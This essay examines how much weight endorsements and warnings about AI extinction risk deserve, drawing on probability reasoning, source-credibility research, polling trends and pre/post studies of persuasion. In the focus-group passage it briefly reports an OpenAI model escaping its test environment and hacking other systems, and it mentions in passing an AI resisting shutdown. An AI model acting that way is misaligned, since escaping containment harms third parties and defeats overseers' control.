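All of this suggests that some endorsements deserve more weight than others. Probability theory gives a way to say how much more. It starts from odds, so that a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9, and then multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives a claim before hearing the endorsement, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a researcher would have a 60% chance of endorsing a warning if it were true and a 30% chance if it were false, the ratio is 2. If a celebrity would be equally likely to endorse the warning in either case, the ratio is 1, and even a sincere endorsement should not change the reader's odds.

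The table works through an invented case in which a reader starts at 1 to 9.

| What the reader hears | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Ten independent endorsements | 2 × 2 × … = 1,024 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
| Ten people repeating one source | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Ten people who partly rely on one source | 4.7 | 4.7 to 9 | 34% |
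| One reassurance of equal strength | ½ | 1 to 18 | 5% |

The second and third rows could come from identical lists of ten names. Goldman shows why they differ. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two people who endorse it. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

[P(X endorses | H) ÷ P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) ÷ P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

where "|" means "given". If Y will follow X whatever the truth is, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Y need not be a slavish follower for this to happen. Someone who copies X only 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided that they are just as likely to copy X's mistakes as X's correct judgements. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In the fourth row of the table, each of the nine later endorsers is slightly better than that, with a ratio of 1.1.

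Y's endorsement adds weight only if Y had some chance of catching X's error. Y might have separate evidence, such as their own experiment, or might look for faults in X's reasons and agree only after failing to find any. Most of the safety researchers in the survey of 111 experts had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, so their agreement probably counts for less than the same agreement among strangers. That doesn't make them wrong. Levy points out that scientists constantly rely on one another, and an outsider will struggle to tell when they do so too much.

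In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's principle that agreement without independence adds nothing, and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. An echo might carry information, for instance, through the choice of whom to echo. If a careful person with access to many researchers decides to follow Bengio, that may be a reason to trust Bengio more. In the invented case, it might raise the ratio for the original source from 2 to 2.5, which would bring the reader's probability to 22%. Echoes from ten people with no special skill at picking sources would still leave that probability far below 99%.

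Even a genuine signature can be weak evidence of a danger, since some people who signed the 2023 pause letter did not agree with it. Reassurances are also weaker evidence when the people giving them are not independent of each other. President Trump and his science adviser both dismissed the warnings, but their views are hardly independent because they belong to the same administration.

### Who was asked, and who refused

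Suppose a campaign can contact 5,000 famous people and needs thirty signatures for its press release. If its claim is false, 2% of them will sign anyway, perhaps because they like the organisers or dislike technology companies. If the claim is true, 4% will sign. That is about 100 willing signers in the first case and 200 in the second, so the campaign will get its thirty names whether or not the claim is true. The list as a whole therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it should barely change a reader's beliefs. A reader who treated every name as an independent endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 2 would mistakenly multiply the odds by more than a billion.

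Knowing how many people refused can reverse what a list of signatures seems to show. The researchers from before would each sign with a probability of 60% if the claim were true and 30% if it were false. Suppose a campaign asks forty of them and twelve sign. Each signature doubles the odds that the claim is true, but each of the twenty-eight refusals multiplies those odds by four-sevenths (40% divided by 70%). If all forty decided independently, their responses together lower the odds by a factor of more than 1,500. A press release that listed the twelve names without mentioning the refusals would look like expert support.

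People may not sign a statement for reasons other than disagreement about the danger. They may have missed the email, disliked one phrase or have an employer who forbids signing. A considered refusal from someone who would normally be sympathetic is the most informative. Max Tegmark did not expect the heads of the major US developers to sign the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so their absence is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. It would have been stronger evidence if a prominent safety researcher had read the statement and refused because they thought the danger was exaggerated.

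Surveys also have a selection problem, but readers can at least see its size. The survey of 111 experts was emailed to 1,090 people, so the 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned were about 85 people, or fewer than 8% of those contacted. Either worried researchers or those annoyed by the subject may have been more likely to answer. A list of signatures, or of famous people who say that AI is perfectly safe, normally doesn't show how many people were asked.

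### Speaking against one's own interest

Suppose the head of an AI company loses money when the public is afraid. If her product is safe, she reassures people 95% of the time and warns them 5% of the time. If it is dangerous, she reassures them 80% of the time and warns them 20% of the time. Her warning is four times as likely if the product is dangerous (a likelihood ratio of 4), so a reader who saw a 10% chance of danger should raise it to 31% after hearing one. Her reassurance should lower it only to about 9%, because she would probably have reassured people even if the product were dangerous.

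By the same reasoning, a reassurance counts for more when it comes from someone who benefits from alarm. A safety researcher whose grants depend on concern about the danger would be speaking against her own interest if she said it was small. Reputation matters in much the same way as money. If Jensen Huang called for strict limits on the chips he sells, or Yudkowsky said he had been wrong and superintelligence would probably be fine, that would be stronger evidence than another statement of the view each man is known for.

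But an endorsement that seems to go against the signer's interests may require little or no sacrifice. The heads of three AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, which named no policy and so did not commit them to giving up anything significant. Musk signed the pause letter while he was founding an AI company. The letter's proposed halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back the leading labs first and could have helped a newcomer catch up. Similarly, an executive who calls for everyone to slow down gives up less than one who slows down alone. Some critics add that a warning can advertise a product by making it sound powerful.

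Insiders, the current and former employees who describe what they saw at an AI company, often seem to sacrifice the most by speaking out. A person who resigns in protest gives up a salary, but they may have already sold their shares or have another job waiting, and a large following can be valuable. The size of their sacrifice depends on how their position compares with the one they would have had if they had kept quiet. Even a real sacrifice is mainly evidence that the speaker is sincere. They could still be mistaken, which is probably a bigger worry than lying when the claim is about future AI systems.

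### What famous non-experts can add

By these tests, a film star's signature is almost no evidence that superintelligence could kill everyone. It may be good evidence of whether the public consents to building superintelligence, since the October 2025 statement made "strong public buy-in" one of its conditions. An actor or a church leader is as good a witness to public consent as Hinton, though a decent poll is better than any of them. A list that includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also shows politicians that people with rival loyalties are willing to support the same demand in public. That can affect whether a law is possible, though it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

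Non-experts can also pass on what experts told them. Ballantyne allows trespassers an "easement", or right of way, if someone from the other field has tested their conclusion and found it sound. A musician who said "I talked to these four researchers, one of whom thinks this is nonsense, and here is what changed my mind" would give listeners names to look up and reasons to compare. Ballantyne recognizes that outsiders may struggle to know whether their adviser is representative of the field. Someone who consulted only Yampolskiy, or only LeCun, would get a very odd picture of expert opinion, but a celebrity who names the people they consulted at least lets others notice this.

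Finally, a famous person can send people to an argument they would never have seen. Noahpinion's example is Zeynep Tufekci, a journalist who argued early in the COVID-19 pandemic that official advice on masks was wrong. Health authorities later adopted her view. She was not an epidemiologist, so the evidence lay in her reasons, which anyone could examine. Noahpinion admits that plenty of other outsiders spread nonsense about vaccines in the same period, so a reader who trusted outsiders in general would have been misled.

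Reassuring figures can contribute in the same ways, with the same limits. Pinker is a psychologist, so he has relevant expertise on how people misjudge dangers, but he is as far outside his field as Hawking was on the question of what a highly capable AI would do. LeCun is a domain expert and his dissent deserves real weight, though readers should discount it for his years working at Meta, as they would discount Hassabis's views for his position at Google. Huang heads a chip company, so his praise for Trump is to be expected whether or not the warnings are right. Cuban drew attention to a claim about feeds that researchers can test, but his fame as an investor is almost no evidence for his judgement that swarms of AI agents are the smaller risk.

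## How do audiences decide whom to believe?

Rightly or wrongly, people deciding whether to believe a warning mostly rely on source cues rather than calculating a likelihood ratio. Source cues are facts about the speaker, such as a job title, accent, party label or familiar face, used as shortcuts for judging what the speaker says.

### What makes a speaker credible

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* explains that psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is whether the speaker knows the answer, and trustworthiness is whether they would give it honestly. The same article describes an experiment in which German participants read an invented news story about superfoods. Some saw it attributed to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected newspaper, and others to the tabloid *Bild*. The story changed more minds when it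 was attributed to the *Süddeutsche*.

Expertise and trustworthiness don't always go together. Sam Altman surely knows a lot about what OpenAI's models can do, but a listener who thinks he is mainly trying to sell them may discount both his warnings and his reassurances.

People may also listen more to someone who seems like them. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* treats similarity as a separate factor from credibility, since a reader can identify with a source that knows very little. When Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, asked people in the United States about 16 AI concerns in October 2025, only two traits, being a woman and being spiritual, predicted concern to more than a negligible degree. If similarity mattered a great deal, women should be less worried than men, since most of the best-known people who warn about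 extinction are men with links to the technology industry. But this is a crude test, because women could have other reasons to worry and still find a female speaker more convincing.

Audiences can also rely on familiarity with a speaker they don't personally know. Someone who has listened to a podcast host for several hundred hours knows the host's jokes, opinions and family troubles, but the host doesn't know the listener exists. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl named such one-sided relationships "para-social" in 1956, when television hosts had begun to address viewers as if chatting face to face. A listener can learn something from this kind of relationship about whether the host is usually sincere, but almost nothing about whether the host understands AI.

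### Weighing the argument or trusting the speaker

The standard account of when source cues matter is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. According to the model, people who are able and motivated to think about an issue judge the arguments, while people who lack the ability or motivation rely on the speaker's credibility or on how many others seem to agree. Chaiken (1980) developed a similar account, in which people often apply simple rules, such as "experts are usually right", instead of processing a message in detail.

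The same person can study one message closely and notice only the speaker in another, all in one evening. An illustrator might read a long article about AI and illustration jobs line by line, then scroll past a clip about superintelligence and notice only that Geoffrey Hinton was in it.

*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) tested part of this account by combining 53 studies with a total of 4,502 participants. In every study, some participants received a message from a credible source and others from a source with little credibility. On average, the credible source moved attitudes by 0.42 standard deviations more than the less credible one right after the message, and by 0.23 more about two weeks later. The size of this effect differed greatly between audiences.

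| Audience | Advantage of the credible source at once | Advantage at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

An advantage of 0.75 means the average person who heard the credible source was more persuaded than about 77% of those who heard the other source. Knowledge made a clear difference only among people who had no opinion yet. Those who already had one seem to have relied on it, however much they knew.

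Many people probably belong in the first row of the table on existential risk, since few of them name AI when pollsters ask what threatens humanity's survival. Who first warns or reassures them could matter a lot, though about half of that effect would be gone within weeks. Someone who has followed the argument between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander belongs in the last row.

These numbers need some discounting when applied to AI, because Kumkale and colleagues left out studies in which participants did not see one source as more credible than the other. The averages therefore compare sources that participants found credible with sources they found dubious. The difference in credibility between Hinton and LeCun is much smaller.

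### The 1951 experiment and the sleeper effect

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on source credibility, conducted in a history class at Yale. The students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how far they trusted a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, Hovland came as a guest lecturer and had them read four short articles on current controversies. Each article had two versions, which used much the same facts to argue for opposite conclusions. Each version was attributed to a trusted source for some students and to a distrusted source for others. The article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for example, named as its author either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students trusted, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*,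 which 1% trusted.

The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Each figure is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Whether atomic submarines were practicable | 36.0% | 0.0% |
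| Whether the steel industry caused the steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Whether television would close movie theatres | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| Average | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The students learned about the same number of facts from both kinds of source, so they had evidently read the distrusted articles but not believed them. On movie theatres, a gossip columnist persuaded slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine did. Hovland and Weiss could not explain the differences between topics, and some are probably due to chance, since each combination of topic and source had around 30 readings. They also had no neutral source for comparison, so the gap might mean that Oppenheimer's name made the argument more persuasive, or only that *Pravda*'s made it less so.

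Four weeks later the gap had vanished. Net agreement with the trusted sources had fallen to about 12%, while agreement with the distrusted ones had risen to about 14%. Hovland had found something similar in his wartime research, where an army film had moved US soldiers' opinions further toward its message after nine weeks than after five days. He and his co-authors called this the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss suggested that people remember a message but stop connecting it with the source that made them reject it.

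The effect was hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven versions of a sleeper-effect experiment with 656 participants in total. Messages from sources with low credibility were no more persuasive after about two weeks than they had been at the start, although the experiments were large enough to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Messages from credible sources became less persuasive over the same period. Gillig and Greenwald also reviewed the earlier studies, including Hovland and Weiss's, and found that none had reported a statistically significant rise for a distrusted source. The decline for trusted sources could explain most of what textbooks had called a sleeper effect.

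One of the study's three messages came from Linus Pauling's writing on vitamin C. Participants who heard it after learning that it was not necessarily factual agreed with Pauling less than people who had never heard it.

Thirty years later, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available studies and found that the effect occurs under fairly narrow conditions. Both the arguments and the reason for doubting the source have to be strong. It also helps if people think about the message and learn the reason for doubt only afterwards. Someone would meet all of these conditions if they watched a video about an AI takeover, found it convincing, and only then learned from a comment that the speaker had invented his credentials. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports a related problem with false news, which is that warnings attached to false stories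 help for a while, but the benefit fades.

Albarracín and colleagues (2017) describe a "sleeper effect for the source", in which a weak argument from a credible person gains influence because people remember who spoke and forget how poor the argument was. The effect depends on the speaker staying credible, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. A famous scientist's careless remark that AI will kill everyone, or that nobody needs to worry, could therefore influence people for longer than its reasoning justifies.

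Hovland and Weiss did not expect a sleeper effect when a person and a position are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and extinction must be linked this way for anyone who has heard of him. Viewers are less likely to form such a link between an unfamiliar speaker in a 40-second clip and the speaker's position.

### Celebrities and creators

Most research on celebrity endorsement concerns products. *The Effectiveness of Celebrity Endorsements* (Knoll and Matthes, 2017) combined 46 studies with 10,357 participants and found that the effect depended largely on who endorsed what, and how. Attitudes to a product improved most, by 0.90 standard deviations, when a male actor who suited the product endorsed it implicitly. They worsened most, by 0.96, when a female model who did not suit the product endorsed it explicitly. Celebrities were also less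 effective than quality seals and awards. If fit matters as much for claims about AI, an actor would probably be more persuasive about AI copies of actors' faces and voices than about whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off.

A celebrity may change what people notice, think or do without changing all three. *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment on Twitter in Indonesia that came close to separating these effects. The researchers persuaded 46 celebrities and organisations, with 7.8 million followers in total, to let them post messages promoting vaccination from their accounts at random times. Some messages visibly came from the celebrity, while in others the celebrity passed on somebody else's words. Users were far more likely to like or share a message when they could see that a celebrity had written it. This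 is good evidence of an effect on attention, but the evidence that the campaign changed beliefs about vaccination was only suggestive.

The Indonesian researchers also found that messages citing a source spread less than messages without one. Naming the experts a famous person consulted would help listeners judge that person's endorsement, but fewer people might see the endorsement.

Creators, who make videos or posts for an online following, have more time to influence an audience. In *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024, and paid some of them for doing well in regular quizzes on the content. The paid participants moved towards more liberal policy positions, whether the creators they followed mostly discussed politics or other things. The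 mainly political creators had more effect on how people voted, but participants found the less political ones more trustworthy, and each political video from those creators had a larger effect. These last two findings fit the idea that a parasocial tie makes an audience less guarded.

None of this research tested how audiences respond when a celebrity or creator claims that AI could cause human extinction. Findings about vaccines and political parties may not apply to beliefs about extinction. Vaccination messages promote a familiar action that people can take soon, and political creators can draw on their audience's existing loyalties. Someone making a claim about superintelligence has neither advantage, but their audience is less likely to have made up its mind.

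### Who delivers a message about AI

Americans consider AI scientists less trustworthy than scientists in general, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). Members of a national probability panel rated AI scientists, scientists in general and climate scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap was smaller for competence, where the scores were 3.65 and 3.91. For sharing the respondent's values, they were 2.67 and 3.19. Climate scientists, rated in November 2023, scored 3.62 for trustworthiness.

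The public mostly accepts that AI scientists have expertise but doubts their other qualities. Their worst score, 2.33, was on unintended consequences. These doubts may not make a scientist's warning less persuasive. A person who thinks AI scientists are careless already partly agrees with Yoshua Bengio, and may be more inclined to distrust LeCun's reassurance. Some respondents may also have taken "AI scientists" to mean company engineers, and others university professors. Walter and colleagues asked about the group as a whole, so the scores do not show how people respond to a particular scientist who criticises the industry.

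An experiment can help answer this by keeping the message fixed and changing the messenger. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,142 people in the United States. One group read nothing. The other four read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist. The text was either positive about AI's effect on the environment, stressing energy savings, or negative, stressing energy use. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

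Brodeur and colleagues compared the effects of positive and negative texts about AI from a scientist or a journalist. On one question, the group that read nothing averaged 8.5. Positive texts raised the average by 20.4 points when they came from a scientist and 20.7 when they came from a journalist. Negative texts lowered it by 28.4 points for the scientist and 30.4 for the journalist. The content made a difference of about 50 points, and the messenger at most two. Across all the beliefs, policies and purchases they asked about, the messenger mattered only for a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with that many outcomes, one such result could easily be luck.

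But the contrast between the messengers was small. The journalists were reporting what scientists had found, so a reader could trust the same scientists in either case. Neither messenger was famous or had an obvious stake in the answer. A test comparing an AI executive with an environmental campaigner might have had a quite different result.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on topics unrelated to AI risk. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose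 about one point less with the AI label than with the human label. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data make a gap of more than about three points unlikely. However, older participants responded less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

This seems to contradict Kumkale and colleagues, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately picked policies on which people had weak opinions, where a source should matter most. The most likely explanation is that both labels claimed expertise, whereas the older experiments compared a trusted source with one that people had reason to reject. The messages also contained a lot of evidence, so readers could judge them on more than their author. Together, the two lines of research suggest that replacing one respectable messenger with another changes little, but that a messenger the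 audience distrusts can make a message much less persuasive.

Focus groups on AI risk in the summer of 2026 fit this pattern. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups, each with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

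Engagious, a message-testing firm, was looking for a script that would build support for AI regulation. It did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, the July result is a warning to campaigners who assume that an executive's confession will impress everybody. If people trust speakers who go against their own interests, the confession should have carried weight with conservatives too. Perhaps they didn't think the executives were sacrificing anything, or they disliked them too much to care.

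In *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a survey by the US think tank Institute for Family Studies, voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with those by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The three men had said different things, so voters may simply have preferred what the Pope and Hawley said. To learn how much the Pope's name adds, researchers would have to attribute Andreessen's statements to the Pope or present the Pope's own statements without his name.

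### Party cues

A party cue tells people where their political side stands. Experiments on subjects other than AI risk leave little doubt that such cues influence opinion. Ma and Miles (2025), for example, invented a US free trade agreement and randomly varied which parties supported it. People were markedly less favourable to the agreement when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it.

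The evidence on AI policy is less direct. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the Greens in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were the most in favour of moderating what AI systems produce, for instance to make it safer or less biased. The study interprets these preferences as a response to party cues because they match what the parties' leaders say, but people could equally have picked a party that already shared their views. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomised a party label, but the label showed which party's candidates had used AI deceptively, not where either party stood on regulation. The 1,477 respondents in this part of the research liked Republicans far better than Democrats, and 41% of them wanted an immediate halt to powerful AI development and a temporary ban on it. This suggests that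 support for a halt was not confined to the left in 2024, though many of these respondents had just read about the deceptive use of AI.

Party and ideology have since become more important. In 2023, similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, after both groups had lived through the same product launches, open letters and alarming interviews, the figure was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives.

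One explanation is that people take cues from political leaders. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), an essay on a security expert's blog, argues that Trump's actions "clarified the ideological alignments" on AI and prompted both parties to work out their positions. On this account, liberals came to associate AI with their political opponents.

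The timing fits fairly well. Walter and colleagues found that in February 2025, liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale in their views of AI scientists, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general. Four months later, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These surveys asked different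 questions, so they can't date the split precisely, but they suggest that most of it opened after Trump had been back in office for some time.

Conservatives' worry about AI barely changed, though it should have fallen if people simply followed their leaders. One reason may be that Republican leaders disagree. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) describes how Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws and pushed for an AI "bill of rights", and how the administration fought an AI safety bill from Republicans in Utah. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Conservatives looking to their party for guidance could therefore find support for either view. It is also possible that conservatives would have become as worried as liberals if Trump had not reassured them, in which case his influence was large. We cannot tell from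 the trend alone whether his reassurance had no effect or prevented a rise in worry.

People can also change their views on AI risk without taking a cue from a public figure. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous only when unsupervised has good reason to worry more if they distrust the new supervisor. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. A Democrat could reach that view by reading about the government's policy, without hearing from any Democratic politician.

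Liberals have also turned against AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans viewed these companies similarly in the 2024 Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, but that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. People who dislike a company tend to expect worse of its products. But politics may also be behind this dislike, since several technology executives have publicly praised Trump. That makes this explanation hard to separate from the first. Liberals may also have found the same warnings more convincing than other people did, as they did in the Engagious groups.

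Part of the change YouGov measured may come from a shift in who identifies as liberal, since the people who called themselves liberal in 2023 and in 2026 are not entirely the same. If liberals make up about a quarter of US adults, a 19-point rise among them would by itself raise the national figure by almost five points. Yet YouGov's national figure was about the same in the spring of 2026 as in 2023. Either moderates became less worried while liberals became more worried, or much of the rise among liberals came after the spring.

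## How much do warnings about AI change beliefs?

Polls cannot isolate the effect of a warning, so some researchers have shown people a warning and measured their beliefs immediately afterwards. The few such studies on AI mostly found a modest rise in concern. Only some had a proper comparison group, and none measured the same people's beliefs again weeks later.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

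*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Its three experiments included 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group saw no headlines. The other groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, on only one subject, either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in style.

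The table shows how far the existential-risk headlines moved the average answer, compared with no headlines. In Study 1, participants answered questions about what AI is capable of causing; in Study 2, about likelihood and impact; and in Study 3, about all of these. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
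|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem about a quarter of a point more plausible on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction in the table is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

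The quarter-point rise is hard to translate into a probability. For the capability question, respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people were mixing likelihood with impact. Someone could reasonably give a higher rating after learning what a future AI might be able to do, without thinking AI was any more likely to do it.

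Participants can also rate both extinction and biased hiring software a five, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were often what critics were complaining about.

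### Asking the same people twice

A cheaper method is to ask people for an estimate of the risk, show them a warning, and ask again. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, did this in ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants read a news article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

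The observatory also asked which events could cause human extinction, and counted a success whenever someone added AI to their list or moved it up. Between 26% and 64% of participants did so, depending on what they had read or watched. But the measure ignores anyone who removed AI or moved it down. Some people give a different answer when asked the same question again, so even an article unrelated to AI would probably have scored above zero.

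In the main round of a poll by AI Impacts, which had 500 participants, 20% raised their estimate of the risk after reading an argument that AI is dangerous, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated the decoy the third most compelling argument, and two of the real arguments were less effective at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

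In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and the direction of change reversed. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. A split at least as uneven as 21 to seven would occur by chance about once in 80 tries. The comparison between rounds is weak, however, because AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to them. If the effect is real, it matters for the other studies, because most of them showed people a warning with no reply. Outside a survey, someone who watches a clip of Geoffrey Hinton may well see Yann LeCun's reply in the comments.

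The argument from expert opinion, that experts give extinction a substantial probability ("e.g. 5%"), did worst. Campaigners often cite figures like this to justify their concern. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that participants had moved their own estimates towards the experts'. More than half had started above 5%, so moving towards that figure would have lowered their estimates.

### A talk at Harvard

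On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views from surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

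After the hour-long event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. Much of that increase is due to the answer format. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

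Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row describes ten people, two of whom changed their answers. The rest of the pattern is unsurprising, because people who have already read the arguments have less to learn from a talk. However, attendees described their familiarity only after the event. An hour with Soares may have shown some of them how little they had known, and the people he impressed most may have been the most likely to report low familiarity.

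*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, also found little change in beliefs. Participants read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings (including one by Stuart Russell) or a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Their concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed an effect as large as the one at Harvard.

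Kestin and Soares calculate that the upward shift was thousands of times more probable if people tended to move up than if rises and falls were equally likely. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation does not show what caused the shift. Perhaps some people gave a higher number because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction, and would have done the same after an hour with a sceptic. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both.

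A control group would deal with most of this. The organisers could have taken more sign-ups than the hall had seats, chosen attendees by lottery, and surveyed those who missed out at the same two times. Any extra rise among attendees would be the effect of the event on people who want to hear Nate Soares speak.

The talk's effect on attendees doesn't show how it would affect the public. Attendees had chosen an event with a frightening title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of US voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The public might change their views more than attendees did, because more of them are new to the subject, or less, because fewer are willing to listen. Most people would also never attend such a talk. If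 one adult in a hundred attended and shifted upward by six points, the national average would rise by 0.06 points.

Estimates went up at the event even though Kestin raised objections throughout. This may be because Soares was there to answer him, whereas nobody answered the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll.

### Jobs, children and extinction

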